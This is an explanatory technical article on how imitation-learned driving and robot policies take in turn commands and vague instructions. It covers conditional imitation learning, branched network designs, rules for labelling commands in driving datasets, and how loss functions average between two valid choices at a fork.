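# How learned agents interpret coarse and ambiguous instructions

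## Policies, commands and the kinds of vagueness

A learned agent is a machine or program whose behaviour comes from training, on recorded examples or by trial and error, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Some self-driving cars, robot arms, game-playing programs and software assistants work this way. People direct them with short commands such as "turn left", "attack" or "tidy up", which leave out most of the details. A car told to turn left must also choose its speed, its path through the bend and when to brake for a cyclist. How an agent fills in such details depends on its training and on exactly what the command left out.

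The problem is an old one in driving research. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a neural network that steered a van along a wooded path but had no input for telling it which way to go. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017) added such an input, a choice among four commands. Newer systems, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), accept whole sentences and build on models pretrained on images and text. According to *SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the carmaker Li Auto has rolled out a VLA to its customers' cars, and NVIDIA is bringing one to a production Mercedes-Benz.

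### Policies and behaviour cloning

At each time step t, an agent receives an observation oₜ, such as a camera image and a speed reading, and produces an action aₜ, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. The policy is the learned function that maps observations to actions. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) gives a more general form, in which a policy maps a state to a probability distribution over actions, so it can assign all the probability to one action or spread it over several. The state is the actual situation, while an observation is only what the sensors detect. This difference is important here because the state may include what a person is thinking, which sensors can't detect.

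The simplest way to train a policy is behaviour cloning. Researchers record an expert, usually a person, doing the task, and obtain a set of N pairs (oᵢ, aᵢ). They then adjust the parameters θ of a neural network F until its output for each recorded observation comes close to what the expert did. Codevilla and colleagues write the objective as

minimise over θ: Σᵢ ℓ( F(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

where the loss ℓ is a number that grows with the distance between the two actions. In their driving experiments it is the squared error in steering plus a weighted squared error in acceleration. For policies that output probabilities, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains. Either way this is ordinary supervised learning, the technique that teaches a network to label photographs. Its attraction is that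 demonstrations contain skills that nobody knows how to write down; the survey's example is how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that the method assumes the expert acts optimally and the demonstrations suffice to infer the correct action for any given state. In the notation above, some function E must exist such that aᵢ = E(oᵢ). This is close enough to true for lane keeping, because each view of the road requires roughly one steering angle, and a large enough network with enough data will learn it.

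### The intention that the camera does not show

The assumption fails at a junction. Suppose the same driver comes to the same crossroads on two mornings, in the same light. She turns left on the first and drives straight on the second because she is going somewhere else. The images match but the actions differ, so no function E of the image alone can produce both. Recording more mornings does not help, since it only adds more left turns and straight crossings paired with the same image. This problem differs from distribution shift, the better-known weakness of behaviour cloning, in which small errors carry the agent into situations its recordings never covered. Recording a wider range of situations can reduce distribution shift.

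Such junctions are common. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), in *Instructions Before Actions*, drove randomised routes through one city and logged the legal manoeuvres at each junction where they had a choice. Of 321 encounters, 145 allowed left, right and straight on, and the other 176 allowed two of the three. A recording keeps only the manoeuvre the driver took. *Cartender* (2026), a study of language-directed driving, also criticises driving logs in general for holding one behaviour even where several were admissible.

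Pomerleau's driving network had already shown this problem at forks. It had a single hidden layer of 29 units, and he trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road images instead of a human driver's record. The image generator labelled each image with the curvature that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. Forty-five output units stood for directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the most active unit set the steering. Pomerleau wrote that at a fork the network might output "two widely discrepant travel directions, one for each choice", and the steering often oscillated as a result. He does not explain the mechanism, but the design suggests that two peaks of activity were nearly equal, so a small change in the image could change which was higher and switch the steering direction.

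Codevilla and colleagues quote this remark three decades later and add a second difficulty. Even a network that does settle on one branch may settle on the wrong one for the passenger, who has no way of telling it otherwise. Their remedy begins with giving the missing ingredient a name. Let h stand for the expert's internal state at that moment, meaning intentions, goals and prior knowledge. Then aᵢ = E(oᵢ, hᵢ), and the objective becomes

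minimise over θ: Σᵢ ℓ( F(oᵢ; θ), E(oᵢ, hᵢ) )

The problem is that the target depends on h, which the network never receives. One could treat the expert's choice as random and train the policy to reproduce its probabilities, but Codevilla and colleagues reject this on practical grounds. Such a car might steer well and avoid collisions, but it would still wander the streets, turning arbitrarily.

The same difficulty arises outside driving. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) treats the general case, in which some variable influences the expert but is missing from the recorded data. Its example is airline pricing, where the experts know about seasonal patterns and outside events that the dataset omits. The paper's method gives the policy the history of states and actions, which carries partial traces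 of the hidden variable, much as a car's slowing down and moving into the left-hand lane suggests that it is about to turn left. According to the paper's analysis, the imitator can at best reach the expected expert action given that history, and the hidden variable itself remains unidentified. A passenger faces a further problem, because once the trained car is driving, the history is the car's own and may contain no trace of where the passenger wants to go.

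So somebody has to tell the policy. Codevilla and colleagues give it a further input, the command c = c(h), which reports on the expert's intention. The training data become triples (oᵢ, cᵢ, aᵢ), and the objective becomes

minimise over θ: Σᵢ ℓ( F(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

This is conditional imitation learning. While recording, the driver pressed a button near each junction to indicate the intended turn, and afterwards a passenger or a route planner could give the trained car the same signal. The paper states explicitly that the command c need not contain all of the driver's internal state h. Like a car's turn signal, the command can indicate a left turn without indicating the destination, the driver's hurry or how much room she likes to leave around a parked van. Whatever c omits stays hidden, so the original difficulty remains on a smaller scale within each command.

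In much real data, c is inferred from the expert's trajectory instead of coming from h. *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that this is common in real-world driving datasets. Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*, used the same objective on a full-size car with about thirty hours of driving in a European city. Their drivers chose routes freely and pressed no buttons, and the researchers added the route labels later, based on the way each driver had gone. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer put the difference in causal terms. Let S be the driving context, A the action and L′ a label that someone wrote afterwards. Changing the label cannot change a drive that is already over, so P(A | do(L′), S) = P(A | S), where "do" marks an intervention. The label may still predict the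 action very well, because its writer saw how the drive ended. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer do not conclude that such labels are useless for training, and a policy that learned from them may well respond to new commands. But the labels lack the natural timing of real commands, and their writers knew more than a passenger does.

### Three channels for a command

Xie and colleagues distinguish three forms in which a command can reach a driving policy: a symbol, a coordinate and a sentence.

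The symbol is a discrete command, one item from a short fixed list. Codevilla and colleagues use four (follow the road, left, straight, right), and the network receives each as a row of zeros with a single 1. Such a list is easy to learn from but very coarse. If two roads leave a junction to the right, the command "right" doesn't specify which to take. Hawke and colleagues concede that using only three commands restricted them to grid-like junctions, and they chose their test routes accordingly.

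A command can be a coordinate. *MM-Nav* (2025) describes a robot policy that takes recent frames from four cameras and a goal position (x, y), and outputs a velocity. However, a coordinate specifies a destination but not the route to it. When Codevilla and colleagues gave a simulated car a vector to a distant destination instead of turn commands, the car eventually left the road to cut across towards the destination. Driving systems therefore tend to use a target point, which is a coordinate a little way ahead on a route that a planner has already worked out.

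The third channel is a sentence, such as "turn right at the next intersection at 8 m/s", an example from Xie and colleagues. A sentence can express things that no list has a symbol for, and a passenger can give one without a planner. But passengers phrase instructions differently from planners. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer compared 87 manoeuvres that both Google Maps and a passenger had announced. The app named the road in 93% of cases and gave a distance in about a third. The passenger named the road in 1% and never gave a distance, but used words like "here" or "now" for 44% of the manoeuvres, compared with 1% for the app. The comparison covered only one passenger, so the exact figures may not hold for others. Still, "right here", unlike a street name, means nothing without the camera image.

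Some policies accept commands through more than one channel. *VEGA* (2026), a robot navigation policy, takes text, a coordinate or a marked region of an image, and converts each into the same internal format. The channel limits what a command can express, but does not by itself determine whether a given command is specific enough.

### Coarse, ambiguous, underspecified, missing, infeasible

"Vague" covers several different conditions in ordinary speech, and an agent needs a different response to each.

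- A coarse command names an outcome or a direction and leaves most of the behaviour open. "Bring me a glass of water" does not mention which glass, which hand or which way round the table.
- An ambiguous command has two or more distinct readings in the present situation, like "Move the wooden block to the edge of the table" when several blocks are lying there.
- An underspecified instruction omits information that the agent needs to tell an acceptable result from an unacceptable one. "Clean this up", of a desk covered in papers, does not indicate which papers to keep.
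- A command is missing when the agent has reached a choice and nobody has expressed a wish, as when a taxi passenger falls asleep before the fork.
- An infeasible command is one that the agent cannot carry out here: "Put the keyboard inside the cup."

The block and keyboard examples come from *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026), which lists eight classes of instructions that a robot should decline to execute as given. "Clean this up" comes from *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which notes that such phrases leave out the what, where, how and when.

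A coarse command is harmless when the speaker would accept every behaviour that complies with it in the scene. If any clean glass will do, for example, the command doesn't need to specify which one. Almost every useful command has to be coarse, since one that fixed every steering angle would amount to remote control. A command is underspecified when the speaker would reject some of the behaviours that comply with it. It is infeasible when no behaviour in the scene would comply, and ambiguous when it has several readings, each with its own set of compliant behaviours.

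The wording of a command does not determine whether it is coarse or underspecified. "Cook something delicious for me" is merely coarse if the diner eats everything, but underspecified if the diner is a vegetarian. *CLARA* (2023), a system that sorts commands to robots into certain, ambiguous and infeasible, includes this request among its failure cases. The human label was "ambiguous" (the scheme has no separate class for underspecification), but the system's uncertainty score fell just below the threshold, and the robot's first action was to grab the bacon.

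Gaps also differ in how much they matter. *LHAW* (2026), which studies software agents on long tasks, removes goals, constraints, inputs or context from task descriptions. It scores each removable piece by how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it. Removing a trivial or obvious piece presumably does little harm.

It is useful to distinguish ambiguity from omission because an omission may leave no sign in the text. An ambiguous command suggests its possible readings, and a single question can often settle which one is meant. *AM-Bench* (2026), another test of software agents, compared ambiguously worded constraints with constraints that the testers had removed. Agents finished 5.2 percentage points more tasks when the constraint was removed, but every run they finished without the constraint failed the check on it. Ambiguous wording still shows that a constraint exists, which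 may be why it kept some runs from finishing.

The literature uses "missing" in several senses. In *AM-Bench* it means omitted information, and for Yeke and colleagues a "missing referent" is an object absent from the scene, such as a rubber duck that the robot is asked to fetch but cannot see. Here, a missing command means that no instruction is in force. This is common, and was the case in 1,897 of 6,909 moments sampled from the passenger drives of Martinez-Sanchez and Greer. It does no harm on an open stretch of road, for which Codevilla and colleagues provide a default command. At a fork, however, the policy has no instruction about which branch to take, as was the case for Pomerleau's network.

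Infeasibility has several sources too. Besides physical impossibility, Yeke and colleagues list missing capabilities ("Does the orange smell bad?", to a robot with only a camera and a gripper) and contradictions ("Give me the red wooden block without touching it"). *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents, puts checking feasibility at a lower level than detecting missing information in its ranking of skills. This order seems sensible, because there is little point in asking which cup a keyboard should go into if it fits in none of them. In traffic, whether a command is feasible can change within seconds. Xie and colleagues describe three scenes with the same lane-change command. The expert changes lane at once when the next lane is clear, waits when a vehicle blocks it, and stays in the current lane when there is no safe way to change.

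## Training an agent on a fixed set of commands

Training a car to turn when told to takes more than adding a command to the training objective. Codevilla and colleagues, whose paper (revised in 2018) named conditional imitation learning, also had to decide what to record, how to mix the recordings during training, and where to feed the command into the network.

### Recording and training

A person drove a simulated car for two hours through Town 1 of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with two towns. The driver used a physical steering wheel and pedals, kept below 60 km/h and tried not to hit anything, but ignored traffic lights and stop signs, so a policy could not learn from the recordings to obey them. The driver pressed a command button once the next move was clear, and the default command, "follow the road", applied the rest of the time. Each training example consisted of the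 camera image and the car's speed, the current command, and the driver's steering and acceleration.

Each command is encoded as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1, which does not order the commands. *Sim4CV* (2017), a paper on another simulator, instead encoded left, straight and right as a single number, −1, 0 or +1, which places "straight" halfway between the turns. It had no separate value for road with no junction ahead, so it set the number at random there during training to teach the network to ignore it.

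Careful drivers seldom drift towards the kerb, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to get back. For about 12 minutes of the two hours, Codevilla and colleagues added a false steering signal to the driver's own. The signal grew and faded gradually to imitate a policy that steers slightly wrong for some time. In one example, the car drifts to the right for about a second and the driver steers it back over the next second and a half. The car followed the sum of the two signals, but the dataset kept only the driver's steering, so the policy learned to correct the drift but not to cause it. Two side cameras, each turned 30 degrees from the centre, supplied more off-centre views with adjusted steering values, but the researchers found that these alone did not make the policy robust enough. During training, they also randomly varied the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the images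 and blanked out small patches.

The remaining step was to balance the examples by command. The network learned from small batches of 120 examples, with 30 for each of the four commands. Without balancing, the most common kind of driving dominates the loss. If nine in ten examples came from open road, a network could reach a low average error while handling every junction badly. Real recordings are unbalanced in this way. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a driving benchmark of the same name, reports that about 75% of the scenarios in nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings of real driving, involve trivial straight driving. Codevilla and colleagues did not report a version trained without balancing, so their results do not show how much balancing contributed.

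Later work balanced the data differently. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, sorted their examples into eight bins by steering angle and drew equally from each. Hawke and colleagues weighted their examples by steering and then by speed. The choice matters most for the command "straight". Driving straight across a junction takes hardly any steering, so balancing by steering angle puts these examples in the same bin as driving on the open road, where they may remain rare. Balancing by command guarantees "straight" examples a share of every batch.

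### Where the command enters the network

Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks that process the camera image in the same way. Let i be the image, m the speed and c the command. A ten-layer module I turns the image into a list of numbers, and a smaller module M does the same for the speed.

In the command-input network, a third module C processes the command. The network joins the three lists end to end, written ⟨…⟩, and a control module A computes the action from the result:

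F(i, m, c) = A( ⟨I(i), M(m), C(c)⟩ )

The branched network has no module C. It has a separate control module Aᵏ for each command cᵏ, and the command selects which of them runs:

F(i, m, cᵏ) = Aᵏ( ⟨I(i), M(m)⟩ )

In the command-input network, the command is one input among hundreds, and training may give it a large influence or almost none, depending on how much it helps to reduce the loss. The command hardly helps on open road. It may not help much inside a junction either, because once the car has begun to turn left, the image alone shows where it is going. The command is necessary only in the moments before the car begins to turn, which are a small part of any recording. Codevilla and colleagues note that nothing forces this network to take the command into account.

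In the branched network, the command selects which branch runs, so it does not compete with the image for influence. An example recorded under "left" adjusts the left branch and the shared modules, but not the right branch. At the same crossroads, "left" and "right" therefore run two functions fitted to different examples. The command could become irrelevant only if all the branches learned the same function, and recordings of left and right turns at similar junctions train them to differ.

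The branched design guarantees only that the command selects which branch computes the action. Whether the "left" branch has learned to turn left depends on its training examples. If every "left" in the recordings came from a place where the road bent left and offered no other way on, the branch could fit its data perfectly by following the road, and nobody could predict what it would do at a crossroads.

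Branching, however, needs a separate module for each command and enough examples to train it, and a command that can take any value, such as a coordinate, cannot be used to select a module. The command-input network accepts commands of any kind. *MP3* (2021), a driving system that works without a detailed map, combined the two designs. Its command is a pair (a, d), where a is "keep lane", "turn left" or "turn right" and d is the approximate distance to the manoeuvre, as a satellite navigation device would give it. The action a selects one of three networks, and d enters the selected network as an ordinary input. During training, the system added random errors to d, with a standard deviation of 5 m, to imitate an imprecise position signal. The selected network outputs a map of where the route probably lies, so the choice of network affects the steering only indirectly, through the predicted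 route.

### The driving tests

Codevilla and colleagues ran the simulated tests on 50 pairs of start and goal points in each CARLA town, with the points in each pair at least 1 km apart. The policies had trained only in Town 1, and Town 2 has different streets and a different visual style. An attempt succeeded if the car reached the goal within a time limit. A route planner supplied the turn commands to the policies that accepted them. The researchers also measured how far each car drove between infractions (collisions and lane departures).

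| Policy | Success, Town 1 | Success, Town 2 | Km per infraction, Town 1 | Km per infraction, Town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No command | 20% | 26% | 5.76 | 0.89 |
| Vector to the goal | 24% | 30% | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| Command as input | 78% | 52% | 3.97 | 1.30 |
| Branched | 88% | 64% | 2.34 | 1.18 |
| Branched, no steering noise | 56% | 22% | 1.31 | 0.54 |
| Branched, no image variation | 80% | 0% | 4.03 | 0.36 |
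| Branched, shallower network | 46% | 14% | 0.96 | 0.42 |

The policy without commands had no information about its destination, so it succeeded only by luck. The low score of the goal-vector policy is more surprising, because that policy received an accurate direction and distance to the destination at every moment, in both training and testing. Codevilla and colleagues conclude that a simple network does not learn by itself to convert such a vector into a sequence of turns. Choosing the turns requires the street plan, since a destination to the north-east may require a left turn first. The commanded policies received their commands from a planner that had the street plan. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of leaving the route to a planner, and is weaker evidence that a discrete command is a better signal than a coordinate. Comparing commands with target points, which also come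 from a planner, would be fairer.

The difference between the two commanded networks is much smaller. In Town 1, the branched network succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts and the command-input network in 39. In Town 2, they succeeded in 32 and 26 of 50. Chance could produce gaps this small, although the branched network did better in both towns.

The distances driven between infractions give a different ranking. In Town 1, the policy without commands drove farthest between infractions. Codevilla and colleagues call this misleading, because a car with no goal typically takes the simpler way at each junction. The command-input network also drove farther between infractions than the branched one in both towns, which they do not discuss. It too may have met fewer difficult turns because it missed more of them, but the published figures are not enough to tell. They do show that a policy can get better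 at either obeying commands or avoiding infractions while getting worse at the other.

Removing the 12 minutes of steering noise hurt the branched network's performance more than removing the branches did. Removing the random image variation made little difference in Town 1 but reduced success in Town 2 from 64% to zero. A policy can only follow a command such as "left at the next intersection" if it recognises the intersection, and the network trained on unvaried images could not cope with streets that looked different.

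The researchers then repeated the main comparisons on a physical truck at one-fifth scale. They drove it by remote control through a residential area for two hours and tested it on a route with 14 intersections. The remote control had a three-way switch, so the only commands were left, straight and right, with none for following the road. When the truck missed a turn, the researchers gave it a second try and counted a miss only if that failed too. The branched network missed no turns, while the command-input network missed 11.1%. The branched network also averaged 0.67 human interventions per run, compared with 2.33, and finished in 2:19 minutes, compared with 4:13. Without steering noise, the branched network missed 24.4% of the turns, and without image variation it missed 73% and needed 39 interventions. These are averages over three runs on one route, except for the network without image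 variation, which drove only once to avoid breaking the truck. The sample is small, but it supports the simulated result. The command-input network missed about 1.6 turns per run (11.1% of 14), so missed turns account for only part of its 2.33 interventions. The researchers also intervened when the truck hit an obstacle or left the road for more than five seconds.

### Where the command labels come from

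A button press records the driver's intention at roughly the moment when a passenger would speak, but somebody has to press the button during the drive.

In a simulator, a program can issue the commands. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) describes a planner that uses A*, a standard search algorithm, to find a route from the car's position to its goal. At each intersection, the planner issues a command to turn left, turn right or keep straight. It supplies no path or geometry, and the paper describes it as weaker than the directions of an ordinary navigation app. The paper's imitation policy learned from about 14 hours of human driving with the drivers' commands, but it received the planner's commands in the tests, so any difference in timing between the two sets of commands was new to it.

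A program can also do the driving. The 2018 study that balanced its data by steering angle used an automated expert with access to the exact map and the position of every vehicle and pedestrian. The expert recorded 80 hours of driving, compared with two hours by the human driver in the original experiment. *Sim4CV* used a program that picked a random direction at each intersection. Whenever an intersection lay between the car and the furthest point the network had to predict, *Sim4CV* set the command to the direction the car took there.

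Recordings of real traffic usually have no buttons or planner to supply commands. *NAVSIM* explains that nuScenes was made for perception tasks such as detecting objects. To train a policy that follows commands on nuScenes, researchers have to construct the commands afterwards, usually by applying a rule to the path the driver then took.

### A labelling rule worked through

UniAD, a well-known driving model trained on nuScenes, uses a very simple rule, which Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, describe in the course of testing how well current models turn. The model has to predict six future positions of the car, half a second apart. Write them as (x₁, y₁) to (x₆, y₆), where x is the distance ahead of the car's present position and y the distance to its left, in metres. The command depends only on whether the last point of the recorded future lies 2 m to one side:

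- "left" if y₆ ≥ 2
- "right" if y₆ ≤ −2
- "forward" otherwise

Some invented but ordinary cases show how the rule works. The car travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) except where it is waiting.

| What the driver is doing | Sideways offset after 3 s | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching a junction 40 m away, intending to turn left | 0 m, since the car has covered only 30 m | forward |
| Waiting at a red light, indicating left | 0 m | forward |
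| Moving into the next lane on the left | about 3.5 m | left |
| Following a left-hand bend with a radius of 150 m | about 3 m | left |

The rule labels the first two drivers "forward" although they intend to turn left, and the last two "left" although they do not intend to turn off their road. At this speed, it labels any left-hand bend with a radius below about 225 m as a left turn, so the bend need not be tight.

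The rule labels a real turn at a junction correctly, but probably later than a driver with a button would. Suppose a car takes a corner with a radius of 12 m at a steady 5 m/s. It has moved 2 m sideways after about 7 m of the curve. The rule looks 15 m ahead at that speed, so the label changes from "forward" to "left" about 8 m before the corner, or 1.6 seconds before the car begins to turn.

The rule uses only y₆ to reduce twelve numbers to one of three words. It discards the car's speed, the distance to the junction, the lane, the choice of exit, and any intention the driver doesn't carry out within three seconds. Some of this loss is acceptable, since a coarse command is supposed to leave details open. A more serious problem is that the labels don't distinguish a driver who chose to go left from one whose road happened to go left. A policy trained on them therefore learns that "left" means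 drifting left, whatever the cause.

*Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* gives examples of such errors in practice. In one, a car goes straight on at a roundabout but is labelled "turn left" because the path round the island carried it sideways. In another, a driver changes lane early to prepare for a distant turn, and the label is "go forward". According to the paper, examples like this confuse the model about what causes a lane change, because the expert moves sideways under a command that gives no reason to.

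The labelling rule determines which manoeuvres the commands can distinguish. In *Hint-AD*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024) labelled nuScenes by the slope of the path, using one metre of sideways drift in five metres of driving as the criterion. If that is the threshold for a turn, the lane change in the table, with 3.5 m of drift in 30 m, becomes "forward". They also observed that direction commands contain no information about speed, and added labels for accelerating, decelerating, keeping speed and standing still. *ACT-Bench* (2024), a test for models that generate driving video, uses the car's final heading as well as its sideways offset. Adding the heading is enough to tell a lane change from a curve, because the car points along the road again only after the lane change.

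The time horizon is another arbitrary choice. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which introduces a new driving dataset, compared commands based on the next three seconds with commands based on the next five. The command changed in 41 of 483 samples, but the average error of three models over three seconds changed by no more than 0.03 m. That average includes the samples whose command stayed the same. If the whole change came from the other 41, it would be about a third of a metre in each, which is still small for scenes in which the model received a different instruction.

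Labelling commands from the driver's future path also makes open-loop tests too easy. The test compares the model's planned points with the recorded ones, and the command "left" already implies that the last recorded point is at least 2 m to the left. *NAVSIM* criticises this practice for leaking the ground truth into the input. The rule also can't be used while driving, because it depends on the car's path over the next three seconds. The commands must then come from a navigation system with its own definition and timing.

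Gao and colleagues found such differences in timing in two simulators built from real recordings. In one, the command changed less than 5 m before the junction at 7 of 19 places; in the other, it typically arrived 11 m before. They therefore tried issuing the command 40 m ahead on turns that two models, DrivoR and UniAD, had failed. This fixed 2 of 20 failed turns for DrivoR and none of 19 for UniAD, while an irrelevant change made for comparison fixed none for either. Late commands seem to explain few of these failures, although the test was too small to exclude a modest effect.

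Rules can use the map instead of the driver's path. The NAVSIM benchmark derives its commands from the lane graph, a map of which lanes lead into which, precisely to prevent the leak. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025), which adds alternative commands to NAVSIM scenes, spells out a map-based rule. It compares the heading of each lane that leaves a junction, θ_out, with the heading of the present lane, θ_ref:

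- "left" if θ_out − θ_ref > 30°
- "right" if θ_out − θ_ref < −30°
- "straight" otherwise

A place counts as an intersection only if its exits fall into at least two of these classes. This rule handles the earlier cases better. A car at a red light can be labelled by the exit on its route even though it is not moving, and a bend with no other exit does not count as an intersection because it involves no choice. But if a road forks into branches that leave at 20° to either side, both are "straight", so the fork does not count as an intersection and the command cannot specify which branch to take. This situation made Pomerleau's van oscillate.

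Map-based commands still agree closely with what drivers did. Gao and colleagues report that the command gives the correct side for 97% of turns in NAVSIM's training data. But Xie and colleagues point out that NAVSIM does not distinguish a turn from a lane change, so "left" is ambiguous wherever the car could do either. When Xie and colleagues selected scenes with unsafe commands for a test, they had to make sure that both readings were unsafe.

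### How current models take the command

*Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding* and *LaWanle* together describe how eleven existing driving models receive their directions. Two of these models, VAD and ST-P3, use the command to select among finished plans. VAD produces a plan for every command and outputs the one that matches, which is close to the branched design. ST-P3 generates many candidate paths and filters out those whose shape does not fit the command.

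The other nine take their directions as an input, in various forms:

- UniAD has a learned vector for each of its three commands and merges the current one into the internal representation from which it plans. BEVPlanner also converts the command into an internal vector.
- TransFuser, TCP, DrivoR and WA-JEPA place the command beside measurements of the car's own state, such as its speed. In WA-JEPA it occupies four of eight numbers.
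- AutoVLA, a vision-language-action model, reads the command as text, and Alpamayo 1.5 reads a description of the route.
- The model that Gao and colleagues call garage has no command input and receives target points 40, 60 and 80 m along the route.

Putting a command into words does not necessarily add information. *DriveWorld-VLA* (2026), another vision-language-action model, has a slot in its prompt for the active navigation command, with "turn left", "go straight" and "turn right" as examples. The model can process whole sentences, but these phrases contain the same information as a one-hot vector with three entries. If a labelling rule wrongly classifies a bend as a turn, the text command contains the same error.

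A network that takes the command as an input needs no new branch for a new command, and it can later accept a distance, a route or a sentence. Hawke and colleagues, who also used this design, fed the command in at several stages of the network and found that this made their policy more robust. But these nine models share a weakness that Codevilla and colleagues identified in their own command-input network. The structure of the models does not force them to use the command, so they learn to use it only to the extent that it helps them fit the training data.

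## When one command fits several actions

Suppose a road splits at a Y-junction, with one branch 20 degrees to the left and the other 20 degrees to the right. The map-based labelling rule with the 30-degree threshold labels both "straight", so the training data contain examples of drivers going left and going right with the same view of the road and the same instruction. What a policy learns from these examples depends on its loss function and on how it turns its output into an action.

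### The average of two correct answers

Let a be the direction a driver took, in degrees, with left as positive. Among all recordings with observation o and command c, the directions have a mean μ = E[a | o, c]. If the policy outputs a single number f, its expected squared error is

E[(f − a)² | o, c] = (f − μ)² + Var(a | o, c)

This follows from writing f − a as (f − μ) + (μ − a) and expanding the square. The cross term vanishes because μ − a is zero on average. The variance depends only on what the drivers did, so training can reduce only the first term, which is zero when f = μ. Squared loss therefore trains a policy to output the average of the experts' actions, even if no expert took that action.

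If the drivers took the two branches equally often, the mean is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−20) = 0 degrees, which points the car at the divider. If 70% went left, the mean is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × (−20) = 8 degrees, which still lies between the branches.

| Predicted direction | Expected squared error, 50/50 split | Expected squared error, 70/30 split |
|---|---|---|
| +20° (left branch) | 800 | 480 |
| +8° | 464 | 336 |
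| 0° (divider) | 400 | 400 |
| −20° (right branch) | 800 | 1,120 |

If the recordings are split evenly between the two branches, steering at the divider has half the expected squared error of taking either branch, and the loss does not account for the danger of hitting the divider. More recordings or a larger network do not help, because they only bring the output closer to the mean.

The same formula explains why commands work at an ordinary crossroads. "Left" and "right" divide the recordings into groups in which drivers did roughly the same thing, so each group's mean is a turn that a driver could have made. At the Y-junction, the command leaves recordings of both directions in one group.

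Many driving models use absolute error instead of squared error. The prediction that minimizes absolute error is the median of the experts' actions, which is +20 degrees under the 70/30 split. This direction follows a real branch, but a passenger who wants the other branch can never reach it with this command. Under an even split, every direction from −20 to +20 degrees has the same expected absolute error, so the loss does not favor either branch over the divider.

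### Where averaging helps

Averaging is less harmful for speed than for steering. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) examined a version of the driving model TransFuser that outputs waypoints, the positions the car should reach at fixed time intervals. Waypoints describe both path and speed, since points further apart mean faster driving. The expert program used only four target speeds, 29, 18, 7 and 0 km/h, but TransFuser's waypoints implied speeds across the whole range from 0 to 29 km/h.

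The intermediate speeds appeared when the future was uncertain. TransFuser slowed before a green light, which might have turned red, and in another case its lower speed let it stop in time when a cyclist cut in. Waypoint models typically train with absolute error, so their output should be closer to the median of the expert's possible future positions than to the mean. But when the expert might brake at any of several moments, those positions are spread out, and the median also lies in the middle.

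To test whether this slowing down mattered, Jaeger and colleagues had one part of the network predict the path and another assign a probability to each of four speeds. When the car drove at the most probable speed, it hit other vehicles 1.25 times per kilometre. When it drove at the average of the four speeds, weighted by their probabilities, the rate fell to 0.83. The rate for the original waypoint version was 0.70. The weighted version hit static objects less often than the waypoint version (0.02 times per kilometre instead of 0.10), and the two had nearly the same overall driving score.

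Averaging experts' choices is generally safer for speed than for steering. A speed between "drive on" and "stop" is usually cautious, whereas a direction between two branches leads to the divider. Averaging speeds can still fail at an amber light, where a driver can reasonably stop or clear the junction but should not cross it at half speed. Designers can average over speeds while making the policy choose a single path.

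### Sampling and committing

To choose one path, a policy needs to represent more than one. It can do this by assigning probabilities to a set of possible actions. If a share p of the drivers went left and the policy gives that branch probability q, the expected negative log-likelihood is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This is smallest at q = p, so training makes the policy copy the experts' proportions. Under the 70/30 split, a policy that samples from its probabilities goes left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time. Both branches are real roads, so this is better than steering into the divider. But the proportions reflect where past drivers were going, so a passenger who wants the right-hand branch has only a 30% chance of getting it.

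Sampling causes a further problem if the policy repeats it at every step. If a car is 20 m from the fork and moving at 10 m/s, a policy that draws a new direction ten times a second will make 20 draws before the fork. If the probabilities stay even, the average direction will be within 4 degrees of straight ahead in about three approaches out of four. In those cases the car weaves from side to side and still reaches the divider. The probabilities would probably shift, however, because a car that has drifted left sees roughly what left-going drivers saw. That feedback could settle the choice, though perhaps too late to avoid the divider.

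An agent that always takes the most probable action avoids random draws. However, if two actions are almost equally probable, a small change in the image can make the agent switch from one to the other, much as Pomerleau's van oscillated at forks.

A more robust approach is to commit to a sequence of actions. If a plan has six positions and the policy draws each one independently from an even split, all six will lie on the same branch in only one plan out of 32. An autoregressive policy avoids this by predicting each part of the plan from the parts before it:

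P(a₁, …, a_M | S) = P(a₁ | S) × P(a₂ | a₁, S) × … × P(a_M | a₁, …, a_M₋₁, S)

S is all the input the policy has received, including the command. Once the first positions in a plan lead left, the probabilities for later positions can favour the left branch too. This makes each plan consistent, but a car usually carries out only the start of a plan before making another, which may take the other branch. Following each plan for longer would reduce this switching, but the car would react later to a cyclist or a braking vehicle. Giving the policy its previous actions as an input is a compromise, because the policy can then continue what it began but does not have to.

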